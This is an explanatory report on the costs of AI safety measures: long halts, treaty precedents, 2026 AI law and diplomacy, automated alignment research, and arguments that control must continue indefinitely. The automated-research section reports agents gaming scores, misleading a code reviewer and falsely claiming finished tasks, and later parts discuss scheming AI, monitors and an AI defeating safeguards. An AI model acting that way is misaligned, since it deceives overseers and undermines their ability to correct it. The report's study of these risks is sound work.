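A treaty also has to survive changes of leadership. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly reported that it was complying, but a new US president withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. If two governments each had a 5% chance every year of getting leaders who would abandon a treaty, the chance that both would stay in it for ten years would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

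### Halts designed to last for decades

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, describes four possible futures and favours one called "Off Switch and Halt". Governments would first build an off switch, meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to monitor and stop dangerous AI work. They could do this without agreeing that a halt was necessary. They might later use it to stop worldwide development of the most advanced AI until researchers had good reason to be confident that they could continue without catastrophic risk. MIRI thinks that reaching that point could take decades of research.

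MIRI's *Summary* describes one way a halt might begin. An AI disaster persuades governments to pause briefly, and they use that time to prepare a stable long-term ban. People could still use many kinds of AI, including narrow systems for biology and medicine.

The draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- a strong field of alignment research that has been solving problems successfully for years
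- established agreement that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI
- a globally monitored project that develops advanced AI with due caution

World leaders might add further conditions for ending the treaty, such as a solution to mass unemployment. The treaty's costs are temporary in principle, because its drafters can specify what would end them. In practice, much would depend on who decided whether researchers agreed and how many years of success were enough.

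The treaty would also be hard to weaken, because the Executive Council would have to agree unanimously to any amendment. The Council would hold a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They prefer to prepare for a long halt, which leaders could shorten if they later thought that was safe.

They want the halt to cover the whole world because a smaller one would gain little time. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. The coalition would therefore pressure countries outside it, first with diplomacy and sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres. The threat of force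 would have to stay credible for as long as the halt lasted.

Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty might still fail. If leaders suspected that a secret project was about to succeed, they would have to choose between trusting the treaty and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

Carlsmith is more optimistic that limits on AI can last a few years than a few decades. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years by controlling computing power alone, with rules that tighten as algorithms improve. He prefers standards for each new level of capability, with a way to approve the next step, to one long pause. Such standards would give governments a reason to stay in the arrangement, but they depend on solving the problem of shared secrets.

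### Temporary bans that never lift

Some people fear that a short AI pause would turn into a permanent ban. Germany's nuclear shutdown is an example from another field. In March 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, the German government shut the country's oldest nuclear reactors for a three-month moratorium, and they never reopened. That summer the German parliament voted to phase out nuclear power, and the last three reactors closed in 2023.

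Some moratoriums on research have been temporary. In 1974 biologists agreed to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and the experiments soon resumed under safety guidelines. In 2014 the American government stopped funding some experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted that restriction in 2017. In both cases, scientists could describe safeguards that would allow the work to continue.

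Advanced AI might be more like the German case, because nobody has a test that can prove an AI system isn't hiding its intentions. If governments required proof, a six-month pause could last for decades. People who opposed AI for other reasons, such as job losses, would then have grounds to defend the ban. Critics add that keeping such a ban in force as computing became cheaper might require a global police state. One reply is that governments could also ban research on algorithms and chips, and that enforcing this should be easier than watching every computer. MIRI takes this approach, which needs the inspections of researchers described above.

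A long ban can also be dangerous to end. If people keep making chips during the ban, developers can use all of them at once when it lifts. The AI Futures Project warns that AI might then advance very fast. In Gan's scenario, the effect of a pause depends on when it starts. A 12-month pause at the beginning adds only about 0.03 to the cumulative hazard while the lab waits, because its first model isn't very dangerous. Afterwards, the pause reduces the hazard by about 0.20, because the lab catches up quickly and spends less time with dangerous models it doesn't yet understand well.

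A lab that pauses later holds a more dangerous model while it waits, and a pause that starts after about month 13 increases total risk. Gan's result assumes that the danger of advancing rises only in proportion to speed. If moving twice as fast were more than twice as dangerous, catching up after a pause could add risk.

One answer to the fear of an endless ban is a conditional pause. A developer would stop only when tests showed that its model had reached a dangerous level of ability, such as being able to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running, and could continue once it had shown that its safeguards worked. Safety researchers would have more capable models to study than under an immediate ban, and more people might support the rule because it wouldn't interrupt development until a model looked dangerous.

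Choosing tests and trusting their results is difficult. Anthropic's pledge to pause depended on such tests, and the company dropped it partly because the tests could no longer show clearly whether a model was dangerous. Scher and colleagues would set low limits on computing power in advance, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear or verify that a trained model has been deleted. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* combines the two approaches, using a limit on computing power to trigger the pause and tests to help set that limit.

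### Three treaties and how they fared

The Montreal Protocol shows how a ban can become cheap to maintain. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. At first, rich countries promised only to halve their use over about a decade. Chemical companies then developed substitutes, governments tightened the limits several times, and rich countries ended almost all production by 1996. A fund helped poorer countries pay for the change, and refrigerator factories that had switched to substitutes had little reason to switch back.

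The Montreal Protocol also had two advantages that an AI treaty might lack. Its members could tighten existing limits without every country having to ratify the change, and scientists could detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again. Secret research on algorithms leaves no such trace. The protocol's burdens have continued, however, because some substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to reduce as well. For AI, the equivalent of a good substitute would be a safe system that worked as well as an unsafe one. Without it, the temptation to cheat on a ban would not fade with time.

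The Biological Weapons Convention has no end date and has never had inspectors. It took effect in 1975, and the Soviet Union, one of the countries responsible for running it, secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president didn't admit the truth until 1992. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The treaty has probably discouraged some countries from making these weapons, but a government that complies can't be sure that its rivals do. An AI treaty without inspections would have the same weakness.

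New START had good inspections but a fixed end date. The treaty, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The two countries had carried out more than 300 inspections by 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic interrupted them. Inspections never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and the two presidents had used it in 2021. The treaty expired in February 2026, when both countries still had thousands of nuclear warheads.

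Governments can change the end date of a limit if they agree in time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with a term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. It has probably kept the number of nuclear-armed states low, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea left and built a bomb. MIRI researchers think an AI treaty would have to do better, because one country building superintelligence could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

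### Law and diplomacy in late 2026

None of the main AI safety laws caps how capable a model may become. The European Union has the strongest binding rules. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Crossing that threshold only brings extra duties for the developer, who must test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The draft treaty would ban training altogether at a tenth of that threshold.

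*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* points out that the European Commission can update the threshold without new legislation. This makes it easier to keep up with better algorithms, but the Commission could also use the power to loosen the rule. Governments can also delay binding duties, as the EU did in July 2026 when it postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028.

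The United States has no comparable federal law. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. These laws make it harder for companies to hide what they do, but they don't limit how fast a company can train a model.

The federal government has used other powers to stop a particular product. In June 2026, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, which Anthropic could do only by switching them off for everybody. Because rival systems could already reproduce the weakness that worried the department, as Anthropic noted, restricting one company did little to reduce the danger.

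On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it is stronger than the companies' earlier promises only in that six of them made it together and in public.

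Four days earlier, the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, due to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements. Both describe talks on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, though the Chinese statement calls the technology AI. Neither mentions limits or inspections.

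On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new restrictions because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Amir thinks these crisis channels can last without much trust, because each country benefits from avoiding a misunderstanding whatever the other does. For the same reason, they don't require either country to give anything up. Barnett suggests rivals could prepare for real limits by telling each other where their large data centres are and how capable their unreleased models have become. Under the plans Bessent described, the two governments would exchange testing methods and incident alerts, but not the locations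 of data centres or the capabilities of unreleased models.

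## Ways to end the cost

Slowing AI development gives people more time, but the danger remains unless they use that time to remove it. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) compares developing AI to exploring a dark cave with patches of slime that release poison gas when touched. The explorers can melt the slime safely with a heat lamp (safety research), look for it with a weak flashlight (risk evaluation), and stand still until the way is clear (restraint). If they only stand still, they may stay safe, but they will never get through the cave.

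Researchers and campaigners have proposed several ways to end the cost of AI safety. Five of them would each end it for somebody at some point, but they differ in what has to be true first and who bears the cost in the meantime.

### Safe designs that nobody gains by avoiding

Developers would pay for research until somebody found the safe and efficient AI that Christiano described, which would be as cheap and capable as any unsafe system. After that, companies couldn't undercut their competitors by neglecting safety.

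Safe AI can cost slightly more than unsafe AI and still be the more profitable choice. Suppose an unsafe design is 3% cheaper to run, but a company that used it would lose 5% of its revenue to fines and departing customers. A company seeking profit would not choose it. Customers and governments can therefore offset the last part of the cost difference, but governments then have to keep inspecting companies and fining offenders.

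Developers can find out whether a safety design uses little enough computing by comparing it with an unsafe system on the same tasks. Checking that the design is safe is much harder, because it could pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody had thought of. Low computing needs would make such a mistake worse, because companies everywhere would adopt the same flawed design, as factories did with the substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons that turned out to be greenhouse gases.

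Some costs would remain even if the design worked. A person who wants AI to help with an attack has a reason to prefer an unsafe system regardless of price, so developers would still need safeguards against misuse and theft. A new and more efficient kind of AI, as looped Transformers might be, could also reopen the gap between safe and unsafe systems. Researchers would then have to make the new kind safe at a similarly low cost.

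### AI systems that take over safety research

Human safety researchers are scarce and slow, so even a long pause might not give them enough time. Carlsmith therefore considers it very important to have AI do the research. Developers would pay for human researchers, and might have to hold back stronger models, until AI systems could do the work at least as well. After that, the cost would stay manageable only if AI sped up safety research enough to keep pace with capability research.

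In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of part of this idea, following an experiment described in its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to correct ten known faults in small, openly available models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

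Five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on a fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a training method, wrote it up, then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests of the fault. The agents could read each other's results before trying again.

The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect one that training closed. The researchers averaged the test scores so that a method got zero if it failed to improve on even one test. They also kept one test secret and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Another copy of Claude read each agent's code to stop the agent from training on test data or copying a stronger model.

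Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the agents' top method also beat the original model on the secret test. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The study also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. They proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults and could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in AI use and a researcher $150, so five agents could overtake the best human idea for about $130, while eight hours of one person's time cost $1,200. (The agents' figure leaves out the chips they used for training.)

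This comparison favours the agents because they made about 150 attempts at each fault and the researchers counted the best, while the people couldn't see their results and try again. Noise in the tests inflates the best of 150 scores. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is the average of six people's proposals. The agents' best method did about 20% better than the best human proposal.

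Chen and colleagues expect people and agents to divide the work rather than compete. People would choose the tests, agents would search for methods, and people would refine the best ones. But agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so for this kind of work people's main contribution may be the tests.

The safer models also lost some ability. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (the version on Anthropic's blog) that scores for following instructions fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers accepted these methods because their check used only 200 instruction-following questions, too few to tell a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points from chance. The agents reduced the faults, but they didn't find a way to do so without reducing ability,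 which would have ended the cost by itself.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet's solution needed only about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet had spent those 60 hours improving its score on the same audit used to measure the 65%. The audit covered only the ten faults, and the early version had already received some alignment training. That version was also only slightly stronger than Sonnet, so the result doesn't show whether AI could align a much stronger successor.

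Some agents cheated, and a monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal it in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Automated safety research might therefore depend on keeping reasoning readable, which is a continuing cost.

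The method also relied on quick experiments. If a fault appeared only after an AI had worked on a task for two days, each test would take two days, and five agents would need 60 days for 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues worry that safety could then improve more slowly than capability, which is usually quicker to test. The agents also can't work on a fault that nobody knows how to measure.

### How automated research could mislead people

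Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the most important safety questions don't have such clear tests. Researchers can measure how often a model lies in an experiment, but they also have to judge whether good behaviour in experiments predicts good behaviour once the model has real power. People are bad at such judgements. Most sciences correct mistakes by trying things out, but a mistaken judgement here could lead to the release of a dangerous AI before anybody noticed.

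Mistakes by AIs doing research might also be harder to notice than mistakes by people. Developers often train AI on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. Current models already make bad errors on difficult tasks. When testers gave GPT-5.5 impossible coding tasks, it claimed in 29% of cases to have finished them. Testers can easily detect that lie, but they might not detect a false claim about a future model's motives.

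Correct studies can lead to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new AI is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. Ten studies test for this. Each is sure to be reassuring if the AI isn't scheming, and has a 50% chance of being reassuring if it is. If the studies are independent and all ten are reassuring, the chance that the AI is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

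Suppose all ten studies rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is false. If it is false, the studies would be reassuring whether or not the AI was scheming. After ten reassuring studies, the chance of scheming would be about 9%, and a thousand more based on the same theory wouldn't lower it much. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for AI researchers than for human ones, because copies of one model share their training and its biases.

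If developers wrongly concluded that AI could do safety research reliably, they might approve an unsafe new model and then use it to evaluate the next one. Even if AI could do this research reliably, developers would still have to pay for computing with every generation and for checks on the research. Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do, so those checks would have to cover the team as well as each agent.

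### A leader that stabilises the world

A country or coalition with a large enough lead could use safe advanced AI to prevent dangerous projects elsewhere. Carlsmith discusses two such proposals from 2024. Dario Amodei, who has since asked the whole industry to slow down, described a coalition of democracies that would control the supply of AI chips, gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the United States to offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept limits on the spread of AI, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

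The leader would give up some of its lead to work on safety until rivals could no longer build dangerous AI or threaten its position. It would need a large enough lead and safe enough AI at the same time, and both are hard to judge. MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, lists how to measure America's lead as an open question. If the leader overestimated its lead, rivals might attack before it was ready. If it overestimated the safety of its AI, nobody would be able to control the most powerful AI system in the world. According to the agenda, an American project of this kind would carry a high risk of loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule.

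The main objection to having a leading country or coalition enforce AI limits worldwide is that it concentrates power. A government that could shut down every dangerous AI project could also use that strength against peaceful rivals or its own critics. Carlsmith calls this one of his central concerns, especially if the leader enforces the limits through AI-powered military dominance, and he applies it to democratic coalitions too. Other countries would have to trust the leader's future governments as well as its present one.

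He also warns that companies or governments might gain extreme power through AI if nobody restrained its development, and that limits slowing only democracies could help authoritarian countries overtake them. He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and requiring them to work openly. A coalition that imposed limits on its rivals would also avoid one problem with a treaty, because it wouldn't have to reveal its own secrets to get approval, but the rivals would have no say in the rules.

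Countries might instead restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that got too far ahead. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed this approach, which doesn't need a dominant leader. Carlsmith thinks it looks dangerously unstable, partly because a country might develop defences against sabotage. MIRI's researchers add that each project's security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists out, yet weak enough for rival governments to see inside. Even if the balance held, every country would have to keep its threat credible indefinitely, so threats of sabotage alone would not end the cost.

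### A halt while people become smarter

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's researchers are clever enough to make superintelligence safe. They want to halt AI development and use the time to make some people smarter than any living genius, so that those people can solve the problem. They would presumably start with human motives, whereas developers have to instil good motives in an AI.

Every country able to build dangerous AI would have to keep the halt going until the enhanced people had finished the safety research. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if the enhancement works on biological brains. Scientists would have to develop the technique and use it to create enhanced people, who would then have to do the research. AI might speed up the first stage, but the last would depend on a small number of people thinking at human speed. If the technique worked only on embryos,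 the halt would also have to last about 20 more years while the researchers grew up.

A brain emulation is a computer model of a brain, detailed enough to preserve a person's abilities and motives. It could run faster than a brain, and people could make many copies of it. Carlsmith thinks trustworthy emulations are still quite far off, although scientists have had some success in predicting brain activity from wiring diagrams. He cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so a much larger effort could make a major difference. AI could speed up the work a lot, but scientists would still need slow physical experiments, so he expects AI systems that can do safety research to arrive sooner than emulations.

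It would be hard to know when to end the halt. If the safety problem is too difficult for the best human minds, ordinary officials can't check the solution. They would have to trust the enhanced researchers, who might disagree with each other or want power. Carlsmith points out that worries about an AI's values and desire for power also apply to enhanced humans. If the researchers were wrong, governments could end the halt and allow an unsafe superintelligence. If the enhancement failed, the world would have waited decades for researchers it never got.

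Success wouldn't end the cost straight away either. The enhanced researchers would probably have to study real AI systems at some point, and governments would then need a way to approve their experiments. In some versions of the plan, the researchers would never return to building AI, but would create emulations of themselves that would try to become more intelligent without losing their values. Governments would still have to enforce the halt on everyone else's AI.

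### Approving one step at a time

Carlsmith prefers a staged regime to one long pause. Developers would need approval for each new level of capability, and no approval would be treated as final. This regime resembles the scaling policies that AI companies have written for themselves.

Developers would face a series of delays. Each would end when the evidence for that step was good enough, and another would begin when they wanted to go further. Developers near the frontier and the officials who judged their evidence would have to repeat this process for as long as capability kept rising. Each step would take less time and work if tests and safety methods carried over from the last one, and more if they didn't.

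The evidence required could also depend on what rivals do. Suppose a developer's next step has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and another year of testing would cut this to 1%. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that a hidden project takes that step first during the year, and that if it does, its system has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. Waiting would then raise the total risk from 2% to 3.9% (10% × 30% + 90% × 1%). If the chance of a hidden project being first were only 1%, waiting would lower the total risk to about 1.3%.

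This flexibility could also weaken the regime, because a developer seeking approval would have a reason to exaggerate the threat from hidden projects. Officials would need their own information about rivals. They would also need tests with clear results, which Anthropic didn't have when it gave up its pledge to pause.

People might recover from one mistaken approval, because the problem could show up before the next step. But small chances of a fatal mistake add up. If the chance were 1% per approval, the total risk over 20 approvals would be about 18%. Splitting one large jump into 20 small steps is safer overall only if people learn enough from each step to make the later ones less risky.

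A staged regime has no single date when the cost ends for everyone. Developers can get the benefits of each level without waiting for a complete solution, but they continue to bear the cost of whatever testing and safeguards the current level needs.

### Why a pause or a tool may be only a stopping place

Carlsmith uses the word "waystation" for an intermediate goal, such as a global pause. Other waystations include brain emulation, a moratorium on particular kinds of AI, and AI systems that can safely do alignment research. Reaching a good waystation makes the remaining work much easier, but people still need a plan for that work.

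He gives two reasons against making a pause permanent. Enforcement would have to be permanent too, which is hard to sustain and could be dangerous, because governments might have to keep powerful surveillance in place forever. People would also never get the benefits of superintelligence, which he thinks could be catastrophic in itself. He believes deciding never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and he expects enforcement to be too imperfect for the decision to last anyway.

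Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, is more hopeful about going without the most dangerous systems. Carlsmith reports that in 2025 Aguirre proposed giving up AI that combines generality, autonomy and high capability, and instead building tool AI, which lacks at least one of the three. For example, a program that predicts protein shapes can be extremely capable but does only one thing, and a chatbot that can discuss almost anything may be unable to act on its own. Aguirre hopes such tools could provide much of what people want from advanced AI.

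The case for making this restriction permanent is strong. If the tools were good enough to cure diseases and speed up science, people would give up much less than under a complete halt. They would also never have to decide whether an autonomous superintelligence was safe, so the kind of mistake Bowkis and colleagues fear couldn't lead anyone to release one legally. The restriction would still have to stop people from building one illegally. Some of the methods Aguirre discusses for controlling chips could help, such as making chips that reveal their location or connect only to approved machines.

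Carlsmith doubts that tools would substitute for autonomous AI as well as Aguirre hopes. Programmers can also easily turn a capable language model from a tool into an agent by letting it use software and repeatedly decide what to do next, so enforcement would have to cover how people use models as well as how they train them. Companies and countries would be tempted to break the rule for as long as it lasted, because allowing autonomous AI could give them a large advantage.

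The earlier comparison between a ten-year window and permanent rules applies here too. If people sometimes broke a tools-only rule and prevention never improved, the rule would eventually become riskier than building superintelligence once, but it could stay safer forever if prevention kept improving.

The risk of building superintelligence might also fall while the rule was in force, because researchers could use those years and the tools to learn how to build more powerful AI safely. In that case, even people who wanted a permanent restriction would eventually have to consider whether to lift it.

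### How to declare that an exit is real

Ending a costly safety measure requires evidence that would have looked different if the danger were still there. A few years without an accident are not enough, because good precautions would produce the same record. Evidence from developers who want to end the measure is also weak unless someone independent can check it.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing reviewers of AI-written research by planting errors in it. Suppose a team plants 100 errors in a collection of AI-written papers, and reviewers find 80 of them along with 12 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the papers originally contained about 15 real errors and three remain. But real errors may be harder to find, because training AI on human approval tends to hide them, so three is probably an underestimate. They also suggest having AI repeat research whose results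 people know but are too recent to be in its training data.

These tests measure how well reviewers find mistakes, but a way to end the cost also has to cover everyone who could cause the catastrophe. If one company discovers a cheap safe design, for example, that doesn't justify ending inspections of companies that can't use it. Governments could lift measures at different times. They might stop requiring human researchers to repeat an AI's work but keep watching for secret projects.

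Declaring an exit is safer if people can go back. In the earlier example of a ten-year window, a 20% chance of misjudging the exit brought the total risk over a century to about 20%. If people noticed the mistake ten years later and returned to the permanent rules, the total risk would be about 14%, below the 18% they would face by keeping those rules for the whole century.

Governments could therefore keep inspectors and emergency powers for some years after lifting a limit, as some countries keep smallpox vaccine. This only works if a mistake in lifting the limit can be reversed. Nobody could recall an unsafe model that thousands of people had copied onto their own computers, and a superintelligence might prevent anybody from restoring the old rules.

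### How long people would have to pay, and how many of them

| Exit | When the main cost could end | Who has to keep paying until then | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap safe designs | When researchers find one that works | Careful developers | Protection against deliberate misuse |
| Automated safety research | When it is reliable and keeps pace with capability | Developers near the frontier | Computing for each generation, and checks on the research |
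| A stabilising leader | When rivals can't build dangerous AI | The leader, and the countries it restrains | Enforcement, and limits on the leader's power |
| A halt with human enhancement | After more than a decade by biological routes; unknown for emulation | Every country able to build dangerous AI | Making AI safe, or keeping the halt |
| Staged approval | One step at a time, with no single end | Developers near the frontier and their regulators | Tests and safeguards at every level |
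| Tools only, for good | Never | Every country able to build autonomous AI | Enforcement and lost benefits |

Researchers can work towards low-cost safe designs or automated safety research without any agreement between countries, but nobody knows whether either will be ready before dangerous AI is. If they come too late, somebody has to bear the cost of a delay, and one company can do that only while it stays ahead of its competitors. Governments would have to enforce a halt or a tools-only rule worldwide. Both policies depend less on a breakthrough in AI safety than on many governments staying committed for a long time.

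The longer an agreement has to last, the more likely it is that a government will withdraw. If each of two governments has the 5% yearly chance of withdrawing used earlier, there is about a 66% chance that both stay in for four years and about a 21% chance that both stay in for 15. Fifteen years might be enough for biological enhancement, but the agreement would probably have collapsed by then.

People can combine several of these ways to end the cost. A short pause could give automated researchers time to find cheaper safe designs, and the rules of a staged regime could determine when to use them. What people do during a pause also determines how much they keep if it ends early. If a halt collapsed after eight years, children from an embryo-enhancement programme would still be too young to do research, but eight years of safety research on real AI systems would leave developers with better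 methods to use when the race resumed. This is one of Carlsmith's reasons for wanting any restraint to leave room for such research. He also expects the first few years of a pause to be the most valuable for it.

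## The case that the cost never ends, and how it could be kept up

Most proposals for ending the cost would leave a smaller one behind, such as inspections to find hidden projects. Several writers argue that the main cost won't end either. Some mean the cost of controlling machines smarter than any human, and others mean the cost of controlling the people and companies that own them.

### The danger that comes after alignment

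Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that safety is an institutional struggle that never ends. If humanity survives very powerful AI, he reasons, either one coalition will monopolise it or it will spread. He thinks a monopoly is unlikely, partly because no country took over the world in the 1940s, when nuclear weapons might have made that possible. If AI spreads, some developers will almost inevitably be reckless or malicious.

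Alignment is enough for safety only if the people who operate AI systems are reliably responsible and no catastrophe comes from the combined effects of many systems. Casper compares aligned AI to nuclear technology, which nearly always does what its users want. But the danger of nuclear war remains, because it comes from governments, not faulty bombs.

Readers raised two main objections to Casper's essay, one of which was that alignment is still necessary. They compared it to high-security laboratories, which are useful even though some researchers study dangerous viruses without them, because governments can't enforce good practice until somebody has worked out what it is. Casper agrees that the practices are worth having, but he thinks existing alignment methods are more likely than not good enough.

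The other objection was to the idea that the struggle never ends. One commenter expects a critical period of a few decades at most, in which humanity hands control to successors, such as AI systems or people with enhanced intelligence, who could solve most of today's coordination problems by being smarter. Casper suspected that this view relied on a small regime taking over from ordinary institutions, which the commenter denied. Greater intelligence would probably help with some coordination problems, such as checking whether a rival is keeping a promise, but it would help less when two sides want something only one can have.

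An older version of the argument starts from technology in general. In *Handling destructive technology*, Christiano (2016) accepted that solving AI control, roughly what people now call alignment, only delays the need for global coordination. He argued that somebody will eventually invent another technology that could destroy civilisation, and the world will have to stop people from using it. He still thought solving AI control would do a great deal of good.

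He defended this with a rough model. Let *P*₁ be the chance that the world learns to coordinate before dangerous AI arrives, and *P*₂ the chance that it learns before the next destructive technology. If AI were the last such technology, solving AI control would be worth 1 − *P*₁, because it would save every world that hadn't learned in time. If another followed, solving AI control would be worth only *P*₂ − *P*₁, because it would save only the worlds that used the extra time to learn. With *P*₁ at 20% and *P*₂ at 60%, the value falls from 80 percentage points to 40.

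Christiano guessed that the value falls by half at most, which means that a world that had failed to coordinate before AI would have at least an even chance of doing so before the next catastrophe. A critic found that figure very high. Christiano had argued that AI could help with coordination as much as it helps people invent destructive technologies, but that doesn't establish an even chance. If he is right about the next technology, AI developers' safety costs could end for good while governments kept paying to control later technologies.

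The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) also describes supplying enough safety as a recurring challenge, as with genetic engineering and nanotechnology. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the basic danger of superintelligence is that it confers power and makes dangerous technologies easier to create, whether or not any AI goes rogue. He thinks much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Better technology can also improve defences, but defenders have to protect everyone, while an attacker may need to succeed only once.

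### A safety machine that can never fail

That imbalance is central for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody should build superintelligence. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he compares controlling it to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Because people can't recover from a failure that kills everybody the way they can replace a stolen password, the software would have to work the first time. It would then have to keep working for a hundred years or more while it learned, changed itself and met people who wanted to subvert it. Yampolskiy thinks developers can keep up for a while, until the gap in intelligence becomes too big.

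*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* says that people may get several attempts at easier versions of the control problem but only one at the hardest, which is controlling an AI that repeatedly improves itself. It predicts that advancing technology will eventually force people to face the hardest version.

An invented example shows how demanding this is. Suppose AI systems make a billion decisions a day that could go badly wrong, or about 36.5 trillion in a century. To keep the chance of a fatal error during that century below 1%, they could average no more than about one fatal error per 3.65 quadrillion decisions.

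Most errors, however, aren't fatal. If other safeguards contained all but one error in a million, the systems could make 10,000 errors over the century and still meet the same standard. This calculation works for accidents, but not for an AI that is trying to defeat the safeguards, because it would look for a way past all of them at once.

Yampolskiy's analogy also has a weakness. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion, but nobody has established a comparable law about safety. He told Info-Tech Research Group in an interview that one of his arguments might be wrong. Humans probably can't control much more intelligent systems forever, but those systems might keep order among themselves, as human societies do without anyone smarter in charge. People would then be safe only if the systems cared about them.

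His own remedy, never building superintelligence, would also have to be kept up forever. But a lapse in a ban would at least leave some room for correction, if inspectors found the project before it was finished.

### Aligned AI and shrinking human influence

People could lose influence even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to function. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumers, who mostly live on wages, account for about 70% of spending. If AI does the work, strikes and boycotts lose their force. A state funded by taxes on AI profits also has little reason to listen to its citizens.

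Competition makes this hard to resist. Companies that insist on close human oversight would decide more slowly than those that let AI decide, and might go out of business. Employers also pay taxes and follow rules for human workers that don't apply to AI. People stop learning skills they expect machines to replace, which makes replacement more likely. The companies that gain from this can then spend their money on influencing laws and public opinion.

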